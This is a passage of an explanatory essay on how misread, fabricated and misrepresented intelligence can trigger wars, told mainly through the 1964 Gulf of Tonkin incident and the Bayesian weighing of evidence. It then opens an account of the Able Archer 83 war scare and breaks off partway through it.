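# Mistaken and fabricated intelligence as a trigger for war decisions

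## How intelligence reaches a decision for war

Governments that consider going to war depend on intelligence, which is information about foreign states and armed groups that specialized agencies gather, often in secret, and interpret for political leaders. Leaders cannot sit in on another country's cabinet meetings or count its missiles themselves. *AI and Expertise*, by a CIA analyst who writes under the pen name William Martin, describes intelligence as leaders delegating "their senses and sense-making" to a service. Leaders who rely on others in this way have few means of noticing their mistakes, and in a crisis may have only hours to look for them.

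On August 4, 1964, two US destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, off North Vietnam, reported a torpedo-boat attack that had not happened. Within three days Congress authorized the use of force that became the US war in Vietnam. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and some Soviet officials may have thought it was cover for a real attack. No war followed, and historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. In October 1990 a Kuwaiti girl told members of the US Congress that Iraqi soldiers had taken babies out of incubators and left them to die. A US-led coalition went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait in January 1991, and investigators later found no reliable evidence for her story. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball invented an account of mobile germ-weapons plants, which US officials used to argue for the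 invasion of Iraq in March 2003. They also cited aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought the tubes were for enriching uranium, but they turned out to be for rockets.

### From a source to a leader's desk

The United States has 18 intelligence organizations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The CIA recruits foreign agents and writes analysis for the president. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, the Defense Intelligence Agency studies foreign militaries, and the Departments of State and Energy have small intelligence offices. The Director of National Intelligence, a post Congress created in 2004, oversees these organizations.

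*How the IC Works*, the intelligence agencies' public guide, divides the process into six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. As an example, suppose a clerk in the defense ministry of Norland, an invented country, tells a CIA officer over dinner that the Third Army is going to the border this month.

That dinner took place partly because policymakers in Washington wanted to know about Norland. The president, the National Security Council and the departments set intelligence priorities, and the agencies assign collectors to meet them. Policymakers can therefore influence what evidence is collected. If they ask only about preparations for an attack, collectors will put less effort into looking for signs that Norland does not intend to attack, and questions that nobody prioritizes may go unanswered.

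The clerk's remark is human intelligence (HUMINT), which comes from people such as agents and defectors. The same news might have come as signals intelligence (SIGINT), from an intercepted order or radar emissions. Either way, it is raw intelligence, a single item that analysts have not yet checked against other evidence. The clerk can distort it by lying or by passing off office gossip as something he read. The CIA officer can distort it by leaving out the clerk's "I think," or stop it by deciding it does not merit a cable to headquarters.

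The next step is translation, which the agencies' guide counts as part of processing, along with decoding messages and putting human-source reports into a usable form. If nobody has time to translate an intercept, it goes no further. If the clerk's verb could mean either "is going" or "is supposed to go," the translator has to pick one, and people who read only the English will not know there was a choice. An editor who prepares the text for circulation can then trim it again or decide not to send it.

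Source validation means checking whether a source had access to what he reports and is telling the truth. The guide has no separate step for it. In practice, the agency that runs the source does much of this work because it knows who he is. It can attach a warning to his reports, or recall them all if it stops trusting him. Other agencies depend on what it chooses to tell them about a report's provenance, meaning where a claim came from and what was done to it along the way. Validation is even harder when a foreign service holds the source, as Germany's held Curveball. The CIA never had access to him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*.

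Analysts then compare the clerk's remark with satellite photographs, intercepts and Norland's newspapers, and write finished intelligence, an assessment for decision-makers that draws on many raw reports. They decide whether the remark means that the Third Army is on its yearly maneuvers or preparing an invasion. They can also leave it out, and their managers can rewrite or hold back the result. The CIA teaches its new analysts to attach caveats to what they write. Even so, an analyst can work meticulously and be completely wrong, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concedes. According to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, the rival hypotheses and source biases that an analyst considered usually do not accompany the finished document.

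For a question as large as whether Norland will attack, the agencies may write a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), their formal joint judgment. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, manages the work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, the council circulates terms of reference that define the issues, and one or more analysts write a draft. Representatives of the agencies then go through the text line by line, assign a confidence level to each key judgment and discuss the quality of the sources with the people who collected the information, according to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*. The heads of the agencies approve the final version. Any agency can press for changes along the way and, if it loses the argument, record a written dissent from the majority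 view. A dissent does not stop the estimate, but readers who reach it learn that the experts disagree.

National intelligence estimates normally take months to produce. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons took three weeks. In *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's report, a State Department analyst regretted that the key judgments did not better reflect the text behind them, since many readers read only the key judgments. The committee did not think that haste had caused the estimate's fundamental flaws.

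The joint process can also shrink without anyone abolishing it. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, added layers of approval that slowed the publication of joint reports, according to Axios' *Gabbard tightens grip on intel assessments after Venezuela clash* (2025). *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026), which draws on interviews with officials, reports that the CIA stopped co-authoring the council's assessments in 2025 and has since resumed work on some of them. A CIA spokesperson told Banco and Landay that the agency "participates fully" (The Jerusalem Post, *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump*). With fewer joint assessments, a leader has fewer chances to see where the agencies disagree about Norland.

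The last step is delivery to the president, through the President's Daily Brief or another briefing. Whoever prepares the briefing chooses what goes on top, aides can keep an item off the agenda, and the president can decline to read it. Sometimes no one can find out afterwards what happened. Griffin recounts in *Estimating the estimators* how a council report came to light in March 2026 with the judgment that even a large-scale US assault would be unlikely to oust Iran's rulers. The administration would not say whether anyone had briefed President Donald Trump on the report before he launched strikes on Iran.

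Some reports skip most of these steps. An aide who hears about the clerk's remark and takes it directly to the president is stovepiping, which means sending raw intelligence straight to policymakers before analysts can check it. An agency can also withdraw a finished assessment long after policymakers have read it. In February 2026 CIA Director John Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 products from the previous decade because, according to the CIA (2026), they had not been independent of political considerations. This is a charge of politicization, which means bending intelligence judgments, or their presentation, to suit a policy. Former officials make the same charge against the administration that ordered the retractions. Two of them and one serving official told reporters, in a story published in The Jerusalem Post, that some analysts now avoid writing assessments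 that conflict with the White House's views.

### Misread, fabricated and misrepresented intelligence

Misread intelligence is authentic evidence from which analysts draw the wrong conclusion. For example, satellite photographs show Norland's tanks on the road to the border, but an analyst mistakes the army's annual exercise for the start of an invasion.

Fabricated intelligence is evidence that someone invented for others to believe. For example, a clerk who wants a visa might make up an order about the Third Army.

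Misrepresented intelligence is an assessment passed on as more certain, or less disputed, than the analysts who wrote it said it was. For example, analysts write that Norland may be preparing to attack and that one agency disagrees, but a minister tells parliament that the government knows an attack is coming.

The falsehood enters at a different place in each case, so different people have the chance to catch it. Source validation might expose the clerk, but it would not correct the misreading of the tanks, which are real. That takes a second analyst who knows Norland's training calendar. Anyone who can compare the minister's speech with the assessment can spot the exaggeration, but the assessment is secret, and most of the speech's audience will never see it. If the clerk saw a real order and honestly misunderstood it, his report is a mistake, not a fabrication. A single claim can also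 go wrong twice, as when an official removes the doubts from a fabricated report.

### Trigger and pretext

Bad intelligence is a trigger for war if leaders would have decided differently without it, and a pretext if they use it to support a decision they have already made. Suppose Norland's neighbor hears a clerk's false story about Norland's Third Army and strikes first. The story was a trigger if the neighbor had no plan to fight and would otherwise have stayed at peace. It was a pretext if the neighbor's president had settled on war in the spring and used the story in a speech that autumn.

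Intelligence can be a pretext even if it is true, and a leader can use it as one without lying. The president may have believed all of the clerk's story and still have been going to war anyway.

Historians have to infer a report's influence on a decision for war from when leaders gave their orders, what they said in private beforehand, and whether they reconsidered when they learned of doubts about the evidence. That influence may differ from one decision-maker to another. A report that didn't change the president's mind may have persuaded legislators whose votes he needed, which makes it a pretext for him and a trigger for them. It may also have determined when a war began but not whether there would be one.

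### How far one report should move a judgment

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives a standard for how much a new piece of evidence should change a belief. The CIA experimented with it in the 1960s, and one of its analysts, Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, explained the version that uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

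The prior odds are how likely war seemed, compared with no war, before the new evidence arrived. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if war is coming than if it is not. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which become the prior odds for the next piece of evidence.

Suppose the odds of an attack by Norland are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 percent, and then news arrives that troops are moving to the border. Zlotnick, who uses the same kind of evidence as his illustration, assumes it is twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 2. The news therefore doubles the odds of war to 2 to 10, or about 17 percent, but peace is still five times as likely.

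If three agencies each circulate the news but all rely on the same clerk, a reader who takes their reports for three separate confirmations will multiply the odds by 2 three times and arrive at 8 to 10, or about 44 percent, even though nothing in Norland has changed. This mistake, counting reports as independent when they share an origin, is false corroboration. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes how the CIA's experimenters guarded against a related kind of double counting. They treated several reports of one event as a single piece of evidence, and let the number of reports affect only their estimate of whether the event had happened.

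Analysts who weighed evidence with likelihood ratios also had a correction for doubtful sources. If a report might be invented, the analyst estimates the probability that it is true and uses that figure as an exponent on the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2 from a source whom the analyst trusts half the time shrinks to about 1.4. With no trust at all it becomes 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. But people tend to trust sources who tell them what they already think. Zlotnick suggests that in 1962 an analyst might have doubted Cuban refugees who described missiles near Havana because he doubted that Moscow would do anything so foolish as to send them, which it had done. An analyst who expects war can make the opposite error and believe a fabricator. Zlotnick warned that mathematics cannot correct this circular reasoning.

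The likelihood ratio is easy to get wrong because it depends on how a country would act if it did not plan to attack. If Norland only wants to frighten its neighbor into a concession, it will send troops to the border just as it would before an invasion. The ratio is then close to 1, and the troop movement barely helps analysts distinguish a threat from an invasion. Zlotnick thought this happened often near the climax of a crisis, when evidence that looks damning in hindsight was ambiguous at the time.

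Each of the three kinds of bad intelligence distorts the result of this calculation in a different way. In misreading, analysts assign the wrong likelihood ratio to real evidence. In fabrication, they give a false story too much weight. A fabricator who wants a visa would tell his story whether or not war was coming, so its likelihood ratio should be about 1, and the error is to assign a higher one. In misrepresentation, someone changes the result after it has been calculated and before it reaches the leader.

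People seem to be too cautious when they combine evidence using their own judgment. In University of Michigan experiments that Zlotnick reports, volunteers read invented crisis scenarios and judged each event separately. When those judgments together implied odds of 19 to 1 in favor of war, the volunteers typically said 2 to 1. When they implied 19 to 1 in favor of peace, the volunteers said about 6 to 1. These were laboratory exercises rather than real crises, but they suggest that false alarms result more from errors in the inputs, such as inflated ratios and double counting, than from exaggeration in combining them.

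Bayes' rule has limits. In 1967 the CIA tested it on the Cuban missile crisis, using the evidence of 1962. The odds began at 10 to 1 against Soviet missiles in Cuba, moved to 3 to 1 against by mid-September and were even in early October. Because there were few distinct events to count, the result depended heavily on the starting odds, which were largely a matter of intuition. Odds also do not settle what to do, since a leader who believes that a surprise attack would destroy the country may act on a one-in-six chance of one.

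### Where AI enters

Agencies now use AI to translate, sort, summarize and draft, so software is involved in several of the steps where a translator or an analyst could change or drop the clerk's words. The CIA first used AI to generate an intelligence report in 2025, and its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

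## The second Gulf of Tonkin incident and misread signals

The United States bombed North Vietnam for the first time on August 5, 1964, in reply to an imagined attack on its destroyers the night before. Sailors and analysts had misread real radar contacts and genuine intercepts of North Vietnamese naval messages. NSA historian Robert Hanyok later reviewed 122 relevant SIGINT products, most of which no earlier account had used, for his study *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*. The agency printed it in a classified journal in 2001 and released it in 2005.

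### The raids and the first attack

The United States ran two programs along North Vietnam's coast that summer. Under OPLAN 34A, a covert Defense Department plan, South Vietnamese crews in fast patrol boats shelled islands and radar stations. In the other program, which the Navy called Desoto patrols, US destroyers sailed offshore, each with a van of radio-intercept equipment lashed to its deck. Different offices managed the two programs, and officials in Washington did not expect Hanoi to connect them. On the night of July 30, 34A raiders attacked the islands of Hon Me and Hon Ngu. By the morning of August 1, the destroyer *Maddox* was nine miles from Hon Me.

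The next afternoon, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats pursued the *Maddox*. As they approached, a Marine unit at Phu Bai in South Vietnam and a Navy station at San Miguel in the Philippines intercepted reports tracking the ship, orders from shore and a message about launching torpedoes. They also intercepted an order from naval headquarters in Haiphong not to fight by day, which the boats either received too late or ignored. The *Maddox* fired first, with three warning shots, a fact that President Lyndon Johnson's administration never reported. The only damage to the ship was a single bullet hole. Its guns and jets from the carrier *Ticonderoga* damaged all three boats and killed four sailors on one of them.

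Johnson did not retaliate, but he sent the *Maddox* back with a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*. On the night of August 3 the South Vietnamese raided again, firing 770 rounds at a radar site and a garrison, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. That same day Phu Bai had warned that six boats were massing near Hon Me, but the North Vietnamese were looking for the boats they had lost contact with on August 2.

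### The night of August 4

At 6:15 p.m. Gulf time (eleven hours ahead of Washington in Hanyok's account), Phu Bai sent a Critic, the most urgent kind of SIGINT alert, warning of possible naval operations against the patrol that night. At 6:40 it sent a second message naming three boats. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two destroyers, told his superiors that he had information of an imminent torpedo-boat attack and headed for the open sea.

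At about 8:36 the *Maddox*'s radar showed contacts more than 40 miles to the northeast. They never came closer than 27 miles, then vanished. More contacts appeared from other directions. The ships guided pilots to one of them, but the pilots saw no boats, although they could see the destroyers' wakes clearly. At 9:34 a contact appeared 9,800 yards to the east, closing at nearly 40 knots, and at 6,200 yards it turned away. Officers on the *Maddox* took the turn for a torpedo launch, although North Vietnamese crews were supposed to launch from less than 1,000 yards. At 9:40 Herrick reported that he had opened fire.

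For most of the next two hours the destroyers swerved through the dark while the *Turner Joy* fired some 300 rounds. Sonar operators reported more than twenty torpedoes. Herrick and his officers eventually worked out that the sonar was picking up the noise of the ships' own propellers, reflected off the rudders at every hard turn. The man directing the *Maddox*'s main guns never got a fix on a target and thought he was aiming at high swells. James Stockdale, a Navy pilot overhead, saw "nothing but black sea and American firepower." While the destroyers fired, another OPLAN 34A raid was heading north along the coast, until commanders recalled it. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later told senators that the last raid had been the night before.

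At 12:27 a.m. (1:27 p.m. in Washington), Herrick cabled that many of the contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful" and suggested a complete evaluation before anyone acted. About eighty minutes later, he reported that he was certain the original ambush had been genuine, but that the rest was confusing. Johnson had already approved an air strike at about 2 p.m. Washington time.

At 3:33 p.m. NSA issued a translation of what looked like a North Vietnamese report on the battle, with two planes shot down and two ships "sacrificed." Hanyok puts Johnson's approval about half an hour earlier. But he seems to have subtracted five hours from Greenwich time instead of the four that applied during Washington's summer time, so the gap was probably closer to ninety minutes. Either way, the translation cannot have prompted Johnson's first decision.

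The translated North Vietnamese intercept removed doubts that might have reversed the decision to strike. At 4:08 p.m., McNamara telephoned Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, the Pacific commander, and asked whether there might have been no attack at all. Sharp conceded a "slight possibility" and recommended holding the strike until they knew more. After receiving the translation, he told the Pentagon at 5:23 that it "pins it down better than anything so far." Planes left the carrier *Ticonderoga* at 11:30 p.m. Washington time, and six minutes later Johnson announced the strike on television. The pilots destroyed an oil depot at Vinh and hit 33 vessels. North Vietnamese gunners shot down two aircraft. One pilot died and the other was captured.

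On August 7 Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which officials had drafted by June. It let the president take "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on US forces and prevent further aggression. Only two members, both senators, voted against it. Congress was relying on intelligence that had been misrepresented as well as misread. The day before the vote, McNamara had told senators that the Navy "was not aware of" any South Vietnamese actions, "if there were any," although he had told Johnson privately that the South Vietnamese raids undoubtedly had a bearing on the attack of August 2.

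### An order to refuel

The 6:15 warning was based on a message that Phu Bai had intercepted at 4:27 p.m., of which the Marines had caught only the first part. In it, a North Vietnamese commander told three boats, T-142, T-146 and T-333, to make ready for "military operations" that night. The August 2 messages had repeatedly referred to an "enemy" and its position, but this one mentioned neither, so the Marines supplied the target themselves. The Vietnamese phrase translated as "military operations", *hanh quan*, can also mean a long march or movement, which for a boat would be a voyage.

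Navy analysts at San Miguel read the same message as an instruction for T-146 to refuel T-333. They titled their version "Replenishment of DRV Naval Vessel" (the DRV was North Vietnam) and sent it two priority levels below a Critic, about two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting. When a system ranks messages by urgency, the more alarming of two readings will reach commanders first, whether or not it is the better one.

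T-333 was in no condition to attack. It and another torpedo boat, T-336, had been hit on August 2. At 9:40 p.m., as Herrick was reporting that he had opened fire, Phu Bai itself reported that a tug was taking both boats in tow and that T-333 would apparently not join any military operations. The tug had instructions to avoid the American patrol. The boats in the warning spent the night on salvage work. NSA could have told everyone who received the Critic that it no longer had a basis, but did not.

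Louis Giles, NSA's director of policy, defended the warning in *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), an NSA reply to Hanyok. He argued that the Marines' assumption was prudent after August 2 and that most commanders would rather have a false alarm than no alarm. That is a fair defense of sending the warning to Herrick, who had to decide quickly whether to move his ships. But officials in Washington also used the warning as evidence that an attack had happened. According to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an internal NSA history, the warning left Johnson with "no trouble believing" the first news of the fighting. The crews also knew from the warning what to look for, so their sightings were not independent of it.

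### Two messages in one translation

NSA's translation of the supposed battle report also ran together two separate messages, which San Miguel had intercepted four minutes apart. In the first, the North Vietnamese said they had shot at two planes and damaged at least one, and had "sacrificed two comrades." In the second, they said witnesses had seen enemy aircraft fall into the sea and an enemy vessel was "perhaps" damaged. The second message had its own North Vietnamese file number, so it was not a continuation of the first.

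Hanyok thinks the first message was about August 2, when the North Vietnamese also claimed to have hit planes and had casualties aboard T-336. He thinks the second came from the night of August 4, when people on the coast or in nearby boats mistook falling flares for aircraft. If so, the translation combined a report of the earlier battle with a distant sighting of the Americans firing at nothing.

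NSA also changed San Miguel's two "comrades" to two "ships" in its version. The Vietnamese word for comrade is *dong chi*, and the usual word for a boat is *tau*, which American analysts had often seen in this traffic. Johnson wrote in his memoirs that experts had told him the phrase could mean either two boats or two men. Nobody can check the original wording, because the decrypted Vietnamese text and San Miguel's full translation are missing from NSA's archives.

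NSA's translation also left out the times on the North Vietnamese messages. The first was logged for sending at 10:42 p.m., about an hour after the destroyers opened fire and almost an hour before they stopped. Hanyok argues that someone must have written it even earlier, since clerks had to encipher it by hand and Haiphong was probably relaying another unit's report. He cannot show how long those steps took, so the timing alone does not settle whether the message was about this battle. But "all the rest are okay" would be an odd report to send while the fighting was still going on. Officials who saw only the time of NSA's release, three hours after the shooting ended, had no reason to notice the discrepancy.

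The translation was produced by a crisis cell of perhaps fewer than ten people working shifts of twelve to sixteen hours. Some of the linguists were barely a year or two out of language school. One of them recalled that the staff were unsure which battle the message described. They assigned it to August 4 because it had come in while the destroyers were reporting an attack, a decision Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss." The reasoning became circular when officials took the message as proof that the destroyers were right.

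This is false corroboration, and it shows in the list of evidence that McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff drew up shortly before 5 p.m. They had five items:

1. A searchlight had lit up the *Turner Joy* as automatic weapons fired on it.
2. One destroyer had seen the cockpit lights of a boat.
3. A North Vietnamese boat had shot at two US planes.
4. The North Vietnamese had "sacrificed" two boats.
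5. Admiral Sharp had determined that an attack took place.

The third and fourth of McNamara's five pieces of evidence came from the same NSA translation. The fifth also relied on it, judging by what Sharp told the Pentagon within the hour. The other two were sightings of lights by crews who were expecting an attack. McNamara was reading hours-old raw intelligence, without a finished assessment that showed how much of his evidence relied on one translation. Ray Cline, then a senior CIA official, remembered that people wanted the intercepts fast and "didn't want anybody to take any time to analyze" them.

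### What the listeners did not hear

None of the five items addressed the signals that were missing on August 4. On August 2 American stations had heard coastal posts track the *Maddox*, headquarters send orders and boats relay them. They heard nothing of the kind on August 4. They also did not detect the boats' search radar during the supposed attack, though they had picked it up the day before and earlier that day. Hanyok compares the missing signals to the dog that does not bark in a Sherlock Holmes story. On August 6 NSA asked the intercept team aboard the *Maddox* for anything that "provides proof" of an attack, but the team had nothing.

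Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much that silence should count. Suppose that after hearing from the destroyers, an analyst puts the probability of an attack at 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that the listeners had a 5 percent chance of hearing no attack traffic if there was an attack, and a 90 percent chance if there wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.05 divided by 0.90, or 1 to 18. The odds then fall from 4 to 1 in favor of an attack to 4.5 to 1 against, and the probability falls from 80 percent to about 18 percent.

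These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends on the assumed 5 percent chance of missing a real attack. That figure may be too low, because according to NSA's internal history, the destroyers' own radios completely blocked their operators from hearing short-range voice traffic during the incident. If the chance was 30 percent, the odds would still be 4 to 3 in favor of an attack. But only the ships' receivers were blocked. On August 2 the shore stations had followed the Morse messages between headquarters and the boats even during the fighting, and on August 4 they were on alert and heard the same navy arranging a tow. An attack that used none of those channels would have been very unlike the one two days before.

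Giles objected that the lack of an intercepted attack order "cannot conclusively prove" that there was no attack. That is true, but Johnson did not need conclusive proof to order another day's investigation. The listeners also had other evidence. They knew where the suspected boats were, and on August 6 they intercepted a North Vietnamese summary of the week's combat that covered the fighting on August 2 and the air raids of August 5 but did not mention the night of August 4.

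### Boats from another base

In its first summary, issued on the evening of August 4 in Washington, NSA conceded that the three boats in the warning had apparently not taken part. It suggested that other boats had come from Quang Khe, a base to the south, but no intercept supported this. The boats known to be stationed there were Swatow gunboats, which carried no torpedoes.

Hanyok also argues that no boat could have covered the distance in time. The contacts were on the far side of the destroyers, so attackers would have had to circle around them, a trip of about 180 nautical miles from Quang Khe or 140 from Port Wallut, the torpedo boats' base. He assumes they had from 6:15, when Phu Bai sent its warning, until the first radar contact at 8:36. He gives the speed needed from Quang Khe as nearly 70 miles per hour, but his distance and times give 77 knots, or 88 miles per hour. His figure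 for Port Wallut, just under 70 miles per hour, is about right, but he seems to have compared it with the boats' top speed in knots, which makes the excess look like 40 percent instead of about 20.

A larger problem is that boats obeying the order could have left when Phu Bai intercepted it at 4:27, before the station sent its warning at 6:15.

| Supposed base and boat | Speed needed if leaving at 6:15 | Speed needed if leaving at 4:27 | Top speed |
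|---|---|---|---|
| Quang Khe, Swatow gunboat | 77 knots | 43 knots | 44 knots |
| Port Wallut, P-4 torpedo boat | 60 knots | 34 knots | 50 knots |

With the earlier start, a gunboat would have had to run at almost full speed for four hours in heavy swells, but a torpedo boat from Port Wallut could have arrived in time, so speed alone does not rule out an attack.

The difficulty of finding the destroyers is a better argument against an attack. The last accurate position that Haiphong is known to have passed on went out at 4:10 p.m., to a boat busy with the salvage. Port Wallut sent another position at 10:46, but it was wrong by about eighty nautical miles. Attackers would have had to find two moving ships far out at sea, on a dark night under low cloud, without turning on their radar.

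### The reports that NSA left out

Officials had not seen most of the contrary evidence on August 4. NSA did not ask its field stations for all their intercepts until August 7, and many translations came in only then. The agency then had the material to correct itself, but according to Hanyok, it supported the official version of events with 15 published reports, though 122 relevant SIGINT products existed.

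The agency's third summary, on August 6, claimed to "demonstrate irrefutably" that North Vietnamese boats had engaged in planned combat. Part of its evidence was the sentence "Khoai had met the enemy." Hanyok traced this to an order, sent after the shooting ended, telling a crew that T-333 must mobilize *when* it met the enemy. The first summary described two "bombers" shadowing the destroyers. In the original, a merchant ship reported two single-propeller planes coming to look at it. The planes were probably American. Neither summary cited its sources, so readers could not trace these claims. McNamara found the third summary insufficient for his purposes.

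In October 1964 Delmar Lang, an NSA officer, compiled a chronology that used six of the 59 SIGINT products Hanyok counts on the supposed attack of August 4. All six could suggest hostile intent, and Lang described them as "representative samples." The 53 he left out included the reports on the salvage. Senate committees investigating in 1968 and 1975 received material from this chronology, so the products Lang had omitted were still missing from the evidence.

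### The dispute over motive

Hanyok does not think anyone at NSA forged evidence. He writes that the staff believed the Navy, selected evidence that fit its account and explained away the rest. He found no memorandum ordering this and no good evidence of pressure from the White House, but he thinks the pattern shows that the selection was deliberate. He wrote that the fragments were genuine but that someone had taken them out of context, although the U.S. Naval Institute's article says he found that some signals were "falsified."

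Giles accepted that no attack took place but denied that NSA had skewed anything. He wrote that the agency had sent its reports to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and others as it produced them, and that even the doubt over "comrades" had reached the president. He said Lang's chronology was for internal historical use, and he attributed the missing texts to NSA's routine destruction of raw material. Giles also quoted McNamara as telling the Senate in 1968 that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor."

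Hanyok (2006) answered each point in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*. Senator Stuart Symington had spoken the words about the deciding factor, and McNamara had only agreed with them. Lang himself had written to the directors of NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency in August 1964 to propose a joint postmortem, which is hard to reconcile with a purely internal history. The missing papers were numbered reports and their attachments, and NSA had kept the same kinds of papers for other messages from those days.

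Hanyok's argument about the documents is stronger than Giles's. Giles is right that many of the contrary reports circulated, but the summaries were one-sided, and a busy official was far more likely to read a summary than to compare dozens of translations. The motive is less certain. The missing texts are suspicious, but nobody has shown that anyone removed them.

Edwin Moïse (2019), in *Tonkin Gulf and the Escalation of the Vietnam War*, calls the original report of an attack an honest mistake. He adds that the Americans had not been listening to the North Vietnamese navy for long, and could decode its messages but understood little of their context. This account fits the errors of August 4 well but explains less about October, when the analysts had had two months to think.

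Some of those involved never accepted that the attack was imaginary. Lloyd Vasey, chief of staff to the commander of the Seventh Fleet in 1964, made their case in *Proceedings* (2010), the Naval Institute's magazine. He wrote that four sailors on the *Turner Joy* had seen a torpedo wake. Four had seen the silhouette of a boat, and they sketched the right type although none had seen a picture of one before. Two pilots reported gun flashes and a high-speed wake. A chart that combined both ships' records showed tracks that looked like attacking boats. Vasey also cited McNamara's testimony that a prisoner had named the squadron commander from August 2, and that the same name appeared in the August 4 intercepts.

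Khoai's name proves little. He was the commander, and Hanyok thinks he had stayed with his damaged boats to oversee their recovery, which would explain why his name appeared in the salvage traffic. Moïse, in *Vietnam War Bibliography*, calls Vasey's evidence "very selective." Vasey leaves out Stockdale and gives little weight to the pilots who flew to the radar contacts and found empty water. Still, the matching accounts of eight sailors count as evidence, and they are the main reason to start the calculation with odds in favor of an attack. A US Navy museum at Hampton Roads, where Orlikoff (2019), in *Recent Reads*, reviewed Moïse's book, now describes the attack as "notional."

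A similar incident followed six weeks later, on September 18, when two other destroyers on a Desoto patrol fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts in the Gulf and claimed as many as five boats sunk. Searchers found no wreckage or oil. When San Miguel sent a Critic warning of another attack, NSA corrected it, pointing out that the North Vietnamese might just as well be preparing for South Vietnamese raiders. Johnson did not order a strike.

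## The Able Archer war scare and misread intentions

In the Gulf of Tonkin, analysts had to work out whether torpedo boats had attacked two ships on a particular night, and an accurate North Vietnamese logbook would have settled the question. An adversary's intentions are harder to establish. A government may not have decided what to do, its members may disagree, and it can change its mind after analysts have gathered the evidence. The evidence also tends to fit several intentions. For example, a country might put its bombers on alert because it fears an attack or because it is planning one.

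Military exercises are especially hard to interpret because armies design them to resemble war. The Soviet Union had used exercises in 1968 as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia. When NATO rehearsed a nuclear war in November 1983, Soviet officials had to judge whether it was only a rehearsal. Parts of the Soviet air force then went on alert, and US officials had to work out whether the alert was a sign of fear, a routine measure or a show staged for effect.

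### A rehearsal for nuclear war

Able Archer 83 ran from November 7 to 11. In this command-post exercise, officers at NATO headquarters exchanged messages about imaginary battles to practice going from conventional to nuclear war. Nate Jones's *The 1983 War Scare* (2013) published a summary of the scenario that NATO's military headquarters had written. Jones worked at the National Security Archive, a private research institute in Washington that gets government records declassified.

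In the scenario, "Orange," a thinly disguised Warsaw Pact, had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and was using chemical weapons by November 6. On the first day of the exercise, NATO's commander asked for political guidance on nuclear weapons. "Blue," or NATO, then launched nuclear strikes on fixed targets in Eastern Europe. Orange kept advancing, and Blue launched more strikes on the morning of November 11, the day the exercise ended as scheduled.

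NATO held an Able Archer exercise every year, but in 1983 officers also tried out new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and practiced moving from their permanent headquarters to an alternate one. In earlier years the imaginary forces had been on general alert from the start. This time, according to a British report of March 1984 reproduced by the National Security Archive (2025), messages sent before the exercise moved them from normal readiness to general alert in stages. To an eavesdropper, this would have sounded more like a real approach to war. Some officers also called B-52 bomber flights "strikes," though they usually corrected the slip. But according to NATO's summary, there was less nuclear play than in previous years because the scenario began at a lower level of crisis.

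Able Archer was the last in a series of exercises called Autumn Forge, which did involve real troops. About 16,000 US soldiers flew to Europe under radio silence that autumn to practice for a land war. Soviet observers could therefore see a real buildup and then hear simulated orders for nuclear strikes.

Relations between the superpowers were already bad. President Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March. On September 1 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and in October the United States invaded Grenada. NATO was about to install Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which a CIA official thought could reach Moscow in about ten minutes. The most senior Soviet commanders had lived through Germany's surprise attack of 1941. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was too ill to appear in public. In June he had told a visiting American,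 Averell Harriman, that war might come through miscalculation (Simon Miles, *The War Scare That Wasn't*, 2020).

### A warning system that looked for war

RYaN, an acronym from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack," was a Soviet project to detect preparations for a surprise attack. The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign-intelligence service, began it in 1981 or 1982 and brought in its Warsaw Pact partners. In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent some foreign stations instructions and a list of indicators to watch for. Miles describes four categories of indicators, drawing on an East German list from November 1984.

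| Category | Examples of indicators | A peaceful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Political and military | Unusually full parking lots at the White House; officials abruptly leaving dinners; extra maintenance on nuclear missiles | A budget deadline; a domestic scandal; a technical fault |
| Intelligence | Mass destruction of documents at Western embassies; tighter travel limits on Warsaw Pact diplomats | An office move; a spy case |
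| Civil defense | Blood drives; checks on fallout shelters; museums closing to evacuate their collections | A shortage of blood; an inspection; a renovation |
| Economic | Large transfers to Swiss banks; mass slaughter of livestock | A tax change; an outbreak of animal disease |

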